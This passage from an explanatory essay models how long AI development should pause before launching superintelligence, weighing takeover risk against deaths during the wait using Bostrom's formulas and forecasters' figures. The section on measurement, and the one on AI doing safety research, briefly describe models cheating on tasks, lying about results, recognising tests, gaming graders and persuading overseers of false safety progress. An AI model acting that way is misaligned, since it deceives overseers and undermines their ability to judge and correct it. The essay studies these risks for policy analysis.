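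The long delay is also a gamble that the pause will last. If it collapses in year 15, the world will have waited fifteen years for little more safety than it had after three. Anyone who prefers the long delay needs good reason to expect both that the later breakthrough will come and that the pause will last until it does.

### What forecasters have guessed

The most explicit figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group's example covers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts a year and a half, and the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75 percent. The chance falls to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps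 it, and the United States still stays ahead of China.

The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. The numbers also don't isolate the effect of time. Besides slowing companies down, a cap on risk would encourage them to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving, choose safer but more expensive designs, and spend more on monitoring. Some of the 35-point fall would come from those measures. A takeover is also a broader event than the catastrophe in the definition of launch risk, because it could leave people alive but permanently powerless.

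The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted, so we can treat the delay as one year. If the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent came from that delay, one year would remove 47 percent of the risk, close to the halving in the first section's invented table. At the same rate, a second year would remove 19 percentage points and a third year 10, and it would take about seven years to bring the risk below 1 percent. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk would then be compatible with Lifland's belief that making it very small would take many years.

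But two numbers don't determine the shape of a curve. A fall from 75 to 40 percent in the first year would also fit a steady loss of 35 points a year, which would almost eliminate the risk in two years, or a burst of progress followed by a long plateau. The best length of delay would be very different for each curve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) treats the figures as the result of a twelve-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk, but he assumes that the monthly rate is constant.

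Other forecasters start from a much lower risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave such outcomes a median probability of 5 to 10 percent. Delay can't remove 35 points from a 10 percent risk, but if a year of work still removed 47 percent of it, the first year would remove 4.7 points, several times the downside of waiting. If the risk started at 5 percent, the first year would remove 2.3 points. McAleese's guess, from the previous section, was about 1 point for each year of research, with no decline over time.

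On all of these guesses, the first year of delay removes enough risk to outweigh its harm to people now alive. The guesses differ on how many more years would be worthwhile. If the risk starts at 5 percent and each year of delay removes 47 percent of the remaining risk, the fourth year removes only about a third of a percentage point, which is too little to justify the wait. McAleese's steady reduction of one percentage point a year would justify a much longer delay. A person could therefore agree with any of these forecasters that AI development should pause without knowing when it should restart.

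### Why nobody has measured it

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe in a given month. Researchers can compare the number of plane crashes before and after a new safety rule, but they cannot do the same with events that would end humanity, so they have to measure something more common instead.

The obvious way to measure how much risk a delay removes is to track misbehavior. Developers can give each new generation of models the same tasks and record how often the models cheat, lie about their results or break rules. If the rate fell from 8 percent in one generation to 4 percent in the next, that would not show that the launch risk had halved. The newer model would probably be more capable, so each remaining violation could do more harm. It might also be better at recognizing a test, or its developer might have trained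 it to look safe. The AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose whether they have trained their models this way.

Even a real fall in the rate of small offenses, such as cheating on programming tasks, would not show that models had become less likely to seize control when an attempt would succeed. A model that cheats on a task behaves as if it wants a higher score, and nobody knows how closely the tendency to cheat tracks the tendency to seize control, which matters most. Comparing generations also doesn't show how much waiting contributed, since the models differ in size, design and training. To learn that, researchers would need to know how the newer model would have behaved if its developers had released it a year earlier.

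Outside assessors have not yet provided numerical estimates of risk. The AI Futures Project notes that a risk report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, contains none.

Better tests would help, but only slowly, as a calculation based on one of Bostrom's models shows. In the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe, which makes the test far more direct than any real one. A system with a 10 percent risk would pass five such tests in a row 59 percent of the time, and a system with a 20 percent risk would do so 33 percent of the time. For someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely, five passes would raise confidence in the lower one from 50 to 64 percent. A system with an 80 percent risk would almost never pass all five. Such tests can therefore rule out very dangerous systems, but the choice between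 launching now and waiting another year often depends on a difference in risk of a few percentage points.

Gan argues that regulators most need to know how much safety research lowers the danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models. The second seems easier to study. Researchers could take a method that worked on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next, and see how much of the benefit remains. If methods usually stopped working after a generation or two, most of the safety gained in a long pause might disappear once development resumed. These tests would provide evidence about whether the work done in a pause lasts, though they would not give a figure for launch risk.

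### When AI does the safety research

So far, a year of delay has meant a year of mostly human work. If AI systems take over much of the research, far more of it could be done in a year. If they made safety research ten times faster, work that would have halved the launch risk in a year would do so in about five weeks. Risk would fall along the same curve in a tenth of the time, while people would go on dying at the same rate as before. A pause of several months could then achieve most of what would otherwise take several years.

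Carlsmith considers automated research very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But he argues that even if AI systems do all the work, the result depends on how long they have. AI may speed up capability research too. If both kinds of research speed up tenfold, a lab could reach the next dangerous system ten times sooner, and its safety researchers would get no more done by then than they would have without the speedup. A month of delay that holds capabilities still while AI systems work on safety would then be more valuable than a month of delay today.

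The speed-up will probably also be uneven. If a fifth of safety research has to happen at human speed, because people must check results or wait for experiments, the whole cannot go more than five times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Checking may be the hardest part to shorten. Researchers can tell whether a model programs better by running its code, but they mostly have to rely on human judgment to tell whether an alignment method works. An AI system may find it easier to produce arguments that persuade its overseers than to make real progress. People who use language models to grade other models during training already run into this problem, as the models being trained learn to satisfy the grader. If the same happened in safety research, the estimated risk would fall much faster than the actual risk, and a government that relied on the estimate would end its pause too soon.

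Some researchers describe the balance between safety and capability in terms of a safety tax, the extra amount developers must invest in safety to stay out of danger. The tax falls if AI automates safety research before capability research, and rises if capability research is automated first. Capability research may well be easier to automate at first, because it has clearer measures of success.

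On one account, the tax is highest for AI that is somewhat more intelligent than people. Systems at about the human level have few ways to threaten humanity as a whole. Systems far above that level should benefit from methods that earlier systems worked out, and from a much better theory of how to build safe minds. In between, AI may be powerful enough to take over while safety research still lags. If so, a month of delay is worth most in that middle period, and the launch risk could later fall without further pause. The account depends on whether each generation's methods still work on the next, and a completely new design could make them useless.

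The AI Futures Project also thinks time is more valuable late in the process than early, partly because more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. The online summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* accepts some risk of losing control earlier in exchange for more time to make the handover of work to AI safe.

All of this assumes that the pause allows AI-run safety research. Carlsmith stresses that governments would have to permit it deliberately, by leaving researchers access to capable enough models and the computing power to run them. Shutting down nearly all AI development would be simpler, and would prevent AI systems from misleading their overseers about safety. But safety research would then proceed at human speed, and the work that took five weeks in the example would take a year.

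## Calculating the best length of delay

Bostrom weighs the deaths during a wait against the fall in launch risk to calculate the launch date that gives people now alive the most years of life on average. Following one of the 49 combinations in his main table through his models shows how the method works and which assumptions matter. In this example, which is not a forecast, a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

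### Launch now or never

If the only options are launching at once and never launching, the highest acceptable risk is the 97 percent mentioned earlier. A launch that kills everyone with probability x gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than the 40 years they have without superintelligence as long as x is below 97.1 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the average is (1 − x) × 60, and the limit is 33.3 percent.

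The general rule uses death rates. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. If the rates are constant, the average remaining life is 1/m₀ before launch and 1/m₁ after, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent, or from 33.3 to 66.7 percent if people gain only 20 years. If life is ten times as good, the limits are 99.7 and 93.3 percent.

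At a launch risk of 50 percent, launching now gives people an average of 700 more years of life if ageing ends, compared with 40 if AI is never launched. If a successful launch adds only 20 years to people's lives, the average is only 30, so never launching is better.

The model shows only that average life expectancy would rise despite a 97 percent risk that everyone dies. When readers took that figure as a recommendation, Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable". One critic pointed out that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people, though hardly anyone would agree to the latter. A more practical weakness is that the model leaves out the option of launching later.

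### Adding a launch date

The letters from here on follow Bostrom's paper, so p is the launch risk and r, which stood for launch risk in the previous section, measures the speed of safety work. After t years of waiting, the launch risk is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

Here p₀ is the risk today, and r equals −ln(1 − s), where s is the yearly rate of safety progress. When s is 10 percent, r is 0.105.

A person alive today can then expect to live this many more years:

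E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the average number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer, and measure every effect as a share of those 1,400 years. Per year of extra waiting:

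- The launch risk falls by r × p.
- A share m₀ of people die. They would have gained the long life only if the launch had succeeded, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − p).
- People live through the year itself, which is worth one year in 1,400, or m₁.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the fall in risk only just makes up for the deaths, less the small value of the year lived:

r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Solving this for p gives the launch risk at which to stop waiting:

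p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With 10 percent progress, p* is 18.6 percent. The best wait is the time that safety work needs to bring the risk down from p₀ to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the risk starts at 50 percent, the gains and losses from further delay balance after 9.4 years. At that point, safety work reduces the risk by 1.96 percentage points a year. Deaths during the wait are equivalent to 2.03 points a year, but the value of living through the year offsets 0.07 points, leaving a net loss of 1.96.

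The starting risk does not appear in the formula for p*, so it affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should accept at launch. If a launch today had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, the best policy in the model would still be to launch when the risk fell to 18.6 percent, but the wait would be 15.9 years instead of 9.4.

If safety work makes progress, running the model again a year later gives a shorter wait. By then the risk has fallen to 45 percent, the target is still 18.6 percent, and 8.4 years remain. One reader worried that the launch date would never arrive because each new run would give the same wait, but that would happen only if safety work had achieved nothing.

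The best wait is an interior optimum, longer than zero but finite, under three conditions:

- A successful launch lowers the death rate, so m₀ is greater than m₁.
- Safety work makes at least some progress, so r is above zero.
- The launch risk today is higher than p*.

If today's risk is at or below p*, the best choice is to launch at once. If safety work achieves nothing, p* equals 97.1 percent, the limit from the launch-or-never test. A risk above that limit would never fall to it, so the best choice would be never to launch. The model has only one peak because it assumes that each year of safety work removes less risk than the last. With the rising gains described in the previous section, it could have two peaks.

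### How much the exact date matters

The table shows the same case for several lengths of delay. The figures are new calculations from Bostrom's formula (he doesn't give them himself), with expected years rounded to the nearest five.

| Wait | Launch risk | Chance of living until launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 |
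| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 64% | 910 |
| 15 years | 10% | 69% | 62% | 875 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 57% | 815 |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 46% | 670 |

Almost all of the expected years come after a successful launch, so maximizing them is nearly the same as maximizing the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. That chance changes slowly around its peak. Launching after 5 or 15 years instead of 9.4 reduces expected life by about 4 percent, whereas launching immediately reduces it by 23 percent. Waiting 30 years is slightly worse than launching immediately.

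Because the peak is flat, people who accept the model have little reason to argue about whether to wait eight years or eleven, and considerations outside the model can easily decide the date. Waits of 5 and 15 years give the same life expectancy. The longer wait lowers the risk of extinction from 30 percent to 10 percent, but 31 percent of people now alive die during it, compared with 12 percent during the shorter one. Someone who cares only about their own lifespan has no reason to prefer either, but anyone who also cares a little about whether humanity survives should prefer the longer wait.

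A reader who recoded the model found that with a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress, the best wait is eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their remaining life expectancy for the sake of future generations, reducing it from an average of 1,120 years to 1,008, the best wait increases to 11 years.

### Other starting risks and rates of progress

Bostrom's main table gives the best length of delay for a wide range of assumptions, some of them deliberately extreme. The version here is in years and leaves out the results for a starting risk of 1 percent. At that risk, it is best to launch immediately unless safety work removes 99 percent of the risk each year, and even then the best delay is under two months.

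| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 | 58.1 |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| 10% | Now | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

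One entry differs from the table Bostrom posted. For a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, he shows 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years. The reader who recoded the model noticed the error.

The longest waits in most columns occur at middling rates of progress. Fast safety work soon brings the risk down to an acceptable level, while slow work achieves so little that people should accept a much higher risk. The acceptable launch risk, p*, is about 3 percent when a year of work removes half the remaining risk, 19 percent when it removes a tenth, and 69 percent when it removes a hundredth. If the risk today is 50 percent and a year of work removes only a hundredth of it, the risk is already below 69 percent, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

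The formula therefore sets a ceiling on the best wait for most starting risks, no matter how fast safety work goes. By new calculations, the ceiling is 3.3 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, 9.6 years for 50 percent and 20 years for 80 percent. At 10 percent, the upper end of the AI researchers' median estimates in the previous section, it is about 19 months. For starting risks above 97.1 percent, there is no ceiling, and slower progress always lengthens the best wait.

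When the initial risk is 50 percent, the speed of safety work affects the best launch date less than it affects the risk people should accept at launch. If each year of work removed 5 percent of the remaining risk instead of 10 percent, the best delay would be 8.8 years instead of 9.4, but the chance of the launch killing everyone would be 32 percent instead of 19 percent.

The corner solutions have drawn the most criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis in some cases recommends an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk. He expects that most people would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

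The 95 percent result comes from averaging, because a one-in-twenty chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 years people would have without a launch. The basic model gives this result only if safety work removes less than about 0.06 percent of the remaining risk each year. At 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 17 years. But Haggstrom's complaint applies equally to less extreme entries, such as the recommendation to launch at a 50 percent risk when safety improves by only 1 percent a year. That recommendation also depends on whether people would trade their present lives for a chance at much longer ones. Bostrom's next models change the assumptions about how people value those longer lives.

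### Valuing the distant future less

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. Economists often give less weight to benefits that arrive later, but some of their reasons don't apply here, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. Bostrom considers only pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year now.

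If ρ is the discount rate, the best wait becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

In the 50 percent case, a 3 percent rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 15 percent.

Discounting has two opposite effects. It shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, so each year that people live through while waiting becomes a larger share of what they stand to gain, about 3 percent instead of 0.07 percent, which is a reason to wait. But waiting also postpones the good future, which then counts 3 percent less for each year of delay. This effect is smaller because it matters only if the launch would have succeeded. Discounting therefore always lengthens the wait when life after launch is no better than life now.

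Discounting changes the launch-or-never test far more. The 40 years people have without superintelligence count as 18, so success makes life less than twice as long in discounted terms, instead of 35 times as long. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. With no safety progress and a 50 percent risk, the advice changes from launching now to never launching.

With slow progress, some of the waits become very long. If safety work removes 0.1 percent of the risk a year, the best wait is 142 years for a starting risk of 50 percent and 612 years for a starting risk of 80 percent. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and nearly all of them would be dead long before then, so these waits are practically the same as never launching.

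### Better lives after launch

Superintelligence might also make each year of life better. If years after launch are twice as good and the discount rate stays at 3 percent, the best wait in the 50 percent case drops from 11.3 to 6.7 years, and the launch carries a 25 percent risk. With doubled quality, discounting has the opposite effect, as the table shows. The entries for doubled quality with no discounting are new calculations.

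| Discount rate | Best wait if quality stays the same | Best wait if quality doubles | Best wait if quality doubles, with 80% risk today and 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 12.9 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 31.4 years |

Bostrom explains that impatient people don't like to postpone a much better life, so if the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate makes them want to launch earlier. His formula also shows how large it has to be. If life after launch is q times as good, discounting shortens the wait when

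q × (1 − p) > 1

where p is the risk at the best launch date. The left side is the average quality of a year after launch, counting death as zero. If that average is higher than the quality of life today, impatience favors launching sooner. In the 50 percent case, life after launch would need to be about 1.23 times as good. In the last column, where slow safety work leaves a much higher risk at launch, it would need to be 3.4 times as good. Doubled quality is not enough, so discounting still lengthens the wait.

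Further improvements in the quality of life after launch shorten the best wait by less and less. With a 3 percent discount rate, it is 11.3 years if quality stays the same, 6.7 if it doubles and 4.1 if it rises tenfold. A new calculation gives a wait of 3.6 years even if quality were infinite. Higher quality changes the comparison only by lowering the relative value of the years lived before launch. Once those years count for almost nothing, people want the best chance of reaching the good future, and launching too early would lower that chance. Without discounting, even infinite quality shortens the wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years.

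### Aversion to gambling with one's life

The models above treat 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Most people would probably disagree. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. He therefore uses a function in which each additional year is worth less than the one before:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the number of years a person can expect to live, adjusted for quality and discounted, and a higher γ means more risk aversion. Studies in health economics have found that the value people place on a length of life grows roughly as that length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom's main estimate uses a power of 0.74, which makes γ 0.26.

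With a 3 percent discount rate and doubled quality, this lengthens the best wait in the 50 percent case from 6.7 to 8.4 years, with a launch risk of 21 percent. Across the range from the health studies, the best wait varies from 7.7 to 9.0 years. A different function, in which people become more averse to risk as the stakes grow, gives a best wait of 7.4 years.

This amount of risk aversion is mild. When γ is 0.26, doubling a person's years makes them 1.67 times as valuable, so the person would gamble their life on a doubling if the chance of winning were above 60 percent. Many people would want much better odds. For someone who insists on a 90 percent chance, γ is about 0.85, and the same method gives a best wait of about 12 years. The health studies also covered lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether people would value centuries in the same way.

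Bostrom's method also exaggerates the effect somewhat. He applies the function to the average number of years people get if the launch succeeds and to the average if it fails. Those averages already include people who die during the wait, so the model applies risk aversion to the gamble of launching but not to the gamble of waiting. For an individual, dying of cancer two years before a successful launch is as much a lost gamble as dying in a failed one. A new calculation that applies the function to each person's own lifespan gives a best wait of about 7.6 years rather than 8.4.

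The 50 percent case is fairly stable under all these changes, with waits of between 4 and 13 years in Bostrom's tables. The results are much less stable when safety progress is slow. With the same starting risk but only 1 percent progress, the best choice is to launch now in the basic model, wait 29 years with a 3 percent discount rate, launch now if quality also doubles, and wait 4.4 years once risk aversion is included. Someone who expects safety work to be that slow cannot get reliable advice from the model without first deciding how much they value the distant future.

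### Changing the death rate and the lifespan

The basic model's weakest input is its death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which overstates the deaths from a short wait about threefold. Bostrom's assumption that a successful launch ends ageing is also uncertain. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time in the 50 percent case, without discounting, better quality of life or risk aversion. The figures below the first row are new calculations, not Bostrom's.

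| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Death rate constant at 0.75% | 20 years | 6% |
| Death rate starts at 0.75% and rises 3.8% a year | 15 years | 10% |
| People live 60 more years after launch | 19.5 years | 6% |
| 100 more years | 14 years | 12% |
| 200 more years | 11 years | 15% |
| No limit on lifespan | 9.1 years | 19% |

The 20 years in the second row is only a rough check, because the death rate will not stay that low. Using the rising death rate from the section on the cost of delay gives a more realistic 15 years. That is still over five years longer than Bostrom's answer, and it roughly halves the risk at launch. Correcting the death rate therefore matters more than adding a 3 percent discount rate or risk aversion. It also raises the limits on delay calculated earlier. For a starting risk of 10 percent, the longest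 delay that could be justified, however fast safety work goes, rises from about 19 months to a little under five years.

Some readers suggested that cryonics would lower the effective death rate much further. Cryonics preserves people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, those who die during the wait may still get the long life. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods preserve enough for revival, but almost nobody uses them, and he expects the social obstacles to be formidable.

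The length of life after launch matters only if it is fairly short. If Bostrom had assumed a million years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the 50 percent case would have fallen only from 9.4 years to 9.1, contrary to one reader's claim that the change would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Deaths during a year of waiting remove about 2 percent of everything people hope to gain, and a larger gain would not change that percentage. But if people live only 60 years after launch, the year they spend waiting is a meaningful part of their lives, so they can wait longer.

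The last point also shows why the launch-or-never test can mislead. With a 60-year lifespan and a 50 percent risk, launching now gives 30 years on average and never launching gives 40, so the test rules out superintelligence. But waiting 19.5 years and then launching gives about 50.

### People with more or fewer years left

An average death rate hides large differences between people. Someone with ten years left to live has a death rate of about 10 percent a year, and in the 50 percent case the formula gives that person a best wait of only four months. For someone with 60 years left, it gives almost 13 years, so no single launch date suits both. (Both figures are new calculations that treat each person's death rate as constant.) Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

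People may choose a different launch date when they consider others as well as themselves. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait. But younger people also love their parents and grandparents and might accept an earlier launch for their sake, so Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

He then considers prioritarianism, the view that policy should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. This generally favors an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait. Poorer people also have fewer years left on average, because their lower life expectancy more than offsets the younger populations of poor countries.

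Bostrom rejects the view that about seventy years is a full life and further years add little. On that view, the best wait would be considerably longer, because the old would gain little from a launch while the young could lose decades of life. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which a successful launch might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

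## Moving fast first and pausing near the threshold

The calculations so far assume that a year of safety work removes the same fraction of the launch risk whenever it takes place. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and in his later models the rate changes once AGI exists. His advice based on these models is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI and then be prepared to slow down or stop briefly before launching it.

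### The safety windfall

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. The first, which we can call the approach, lasts from today until developers have an AGI they could deploy. The second is any deliberate pause between that point and launch.

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at the start of the pause, once researchers have AGI itself to work with. He calls this a safety windfall. Researchers can then run the system in confinement, look for failures while raising its capabilities slowly, and build oversight into it. They may also be able to use it to do research. Because the burst soon fades, he splits the pause into four stages. The table shows them for his scenario 1, in which AGI is available today and launching it today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

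| Stage of the pause | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Launch risk at end of stage | Highest risk at which launching beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% | about 2% |
| Follow-up | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 8–9% |
| Slow stage | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 27–30% |
| Tail | No end | 2% | | about 43% |

The last two columns are new calculations from Bostrom's formulas. If safety work cuts risk by 70 percent a year, 0.3 years of work leaves 0.3^0.3, or 70 percent, of the original risk, lowering it from 50 to 35 percent. A year at 25 percent then lowers it to 26 percent. The last column follows from the reasoning in the previous section, with a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and mild risk aversion. As before, people should accept a higher risk when safety work is slower.

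At the end of the burst, the risk is 35 percent, far above the highest acceptable risk of 9 percent, so waiting is still worthwhile. At the end of the follow-up, progress drops to 5 percent a year, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 27 percent. The actual risk is then 26 percent, so the best choice in the model is to launch after 1.3 years, with about a one-in-four chance that everyone dies.

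Those 16 months remove 48 percent of the risk, as much as twelve and a half years of work at 5 percent a year. The first month lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, whereas a month at the slow rate would lower it by 0.2. Bostrom therefore thinks a small change in the length of the pause matters more than a small change in the date when AGI arrives. He also thinks the length of the pause is easier to influence than the arrival date, because the date depends mostly on technical difficulty and investment driven by competition, while company leaders or governments might deliberately choose how long to pause.

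### The best pause in eight scenarios

Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, which differ in how long the approach lasts and in whether safety work removes 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk each year during the approach and the slow stage. The burst, follow-up and tail are the same in all eight. The table gives the best pause in years, counted from the arrival of AGI. It leaves out a starting risk of 1 percent, for which no pause is ever worthwhile.

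| Scenario | Years until AGI | Slow rate | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 10 | 10% | None | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
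| 7 | 20 | 5% | None | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 20 | 10% | None | None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The starting risk is the risk of launching today, so when AGI is many years away, work done in the meantime removes much of that risk before the pause begins. In scenario 5, for example, ten years of work that cuts the risk by 5 percent a year lowers it from 50 percent to 30 percent. The pauses therefore get shorter further down the table.

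Some pause is worthwhile in most cases, and none lasts longer than 6.3 years. But the launch after a short pause can still be very dangerous, because the pause ends when safety work has become slow, even if a great deal of risk remains. In scenario 1 with a starting risk of 80 percent, the launch after 6.3 years has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone, and with a starting risk of 99 percent it has a 40 percent chance. In scenario 5 with a starting risk of 99 percent, the risk is still 31 percent after ten years of approach and a 1.3-year pause. These launch risks are new calculations.

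### Skipping the approach

Bostrom next lets the decision-maker shorten the approach to AGI, even to zero, as well as choose the length of the pause. He gives launch dates relative to AGI's default arrival date, so a negative number means an earlier launch. In scenario 5, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best launch comes 8.7 years before the default date. Since AGI would otherwise have taken ten years, this means skipping the approach entirely, pausing for 1.3 years and then launching. In the six scenarios where AGI is not yet available, 34 of the 42 best launch dates are before the default date.

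The next table compares the two plans for a starting risk of 50 percent. The dates come from Bostrom's results, and the launch risks are new calculations.

| Scenario | Best launch if the approach can't be shortened | Risk at that launch | Best launch if it can | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | In 6.3 years | 20% | In 1.3 years | 26% |
| 4 | In 6.3 years | 15% | In 4.1 years | 20% |
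| 5 | In 11.3 years | 16% | In 1.3 years | 26% |
| 6 | In 11.0 years | 10% | In 4.1 years | 20% |
| 7 | In 20.9 years | 10% | In 1.3 years | 26% |
| 8 | In 20.3 years | 4% | In 4.1 years | 20% |

Acceleration makes the launch more dangerous in every scenario. In scenario 8 it raises the risk from 4 to 20 percent. It is still the better choice in the model because fewer people die while waiting and the better life after launch begins sooner.

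Safety gains multiply in the model, which weakens the argument for hurrying to AGI in particular. A year of work at 5 percent removes the same share of the final risk whether it comes before AGI exists or after the windfall. The accelerated plan in scenarios 4, 6 and 8 includes 2.8 years of slow progress, and in the model those years could come before AGI arrives just as well as after. The model favors a shorter total wait that includes the windfall. If keeping an unreleased AGI is itself dangerous, a risk the model leaves out, the slow years would be better spent before AGI exists.

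The advantage of acceleration also depends heavily on Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, a person alive today has a 72 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch under the accelerated plan in scenario 5, compared with 64 percent if the approach takes its full ten years. With the more realistic death rate used earlier, which starts at 0.75 percent and rises, the chances are 73 and 76 percent, so the slower plan gives slightly better odds of survival. Discounting and the better quality of life still favor acceleration, but even with both included, correcting the death rate shrinks its advantage from about 10 percent to 2 percent on the model's scale of value. The accelerated plan then also needs a pause of nearly six years.

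The model also lets the approach shrink from twenty years to zero without extra spending, accidents or loss of cooperation between rivals. The windfall is the same size whether researchers have had twenty years to prepare or none. Unprepared researchers would have fewer tested methods to apply and less experience of how such systems fail, though they might also find more easy problems left to solve. If arriving unprepared halved the windfall, the burst and follow-up together would remove 28 percent of the risk instead of 48. In scenario 5, keeping the full ten years would then be slightly better than skipping them, even at Bostrom's death rate.

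Readers reacted strongly to the paper's idea of rushing toward the danger and stopping just in time. One called it "the Tokyo Drift strategy", in which a driver accelerates toward a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second. Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Another critic expected people to quote the harbor slogan as general support for going faster. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible, but he maintains that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

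Another reason he gives for pausing late is that weaker AI would first have more time to speed up research on ageing, which would make a longer pause more acceptable.

### Where the short pauses come from

Of the 44 recommended pauses longer than zero, 32 last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes that one stage ends and the next begins. At each point, the rate of progress drops suddenly and the highest acceptable risk jumps. These jumps are large, so the actual risk often lies between the values before and after one of them, in which case the best pause ends when the stage does.

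Bostrom chose the lengths and rates as illustrations, so the short pause is largely an assumption of the model. The table varies scenario 1 to show how much the result depends on those choices. The starting risk is again 50 percent unless stated otherwise, and the results below the first row are new calculations.

| Change to scenario 1 | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 26% |
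| Follow-up lasts three years instead of one | 3.3 years | 15% |
| Progress slows smoothly instead of in steps | 2.6 years | 24% |
| Starting risk is 60% | 3 years | 29% |
| Death rate starts at 0.75% and rises 3.8% a year | Almost 6 years | 21% |

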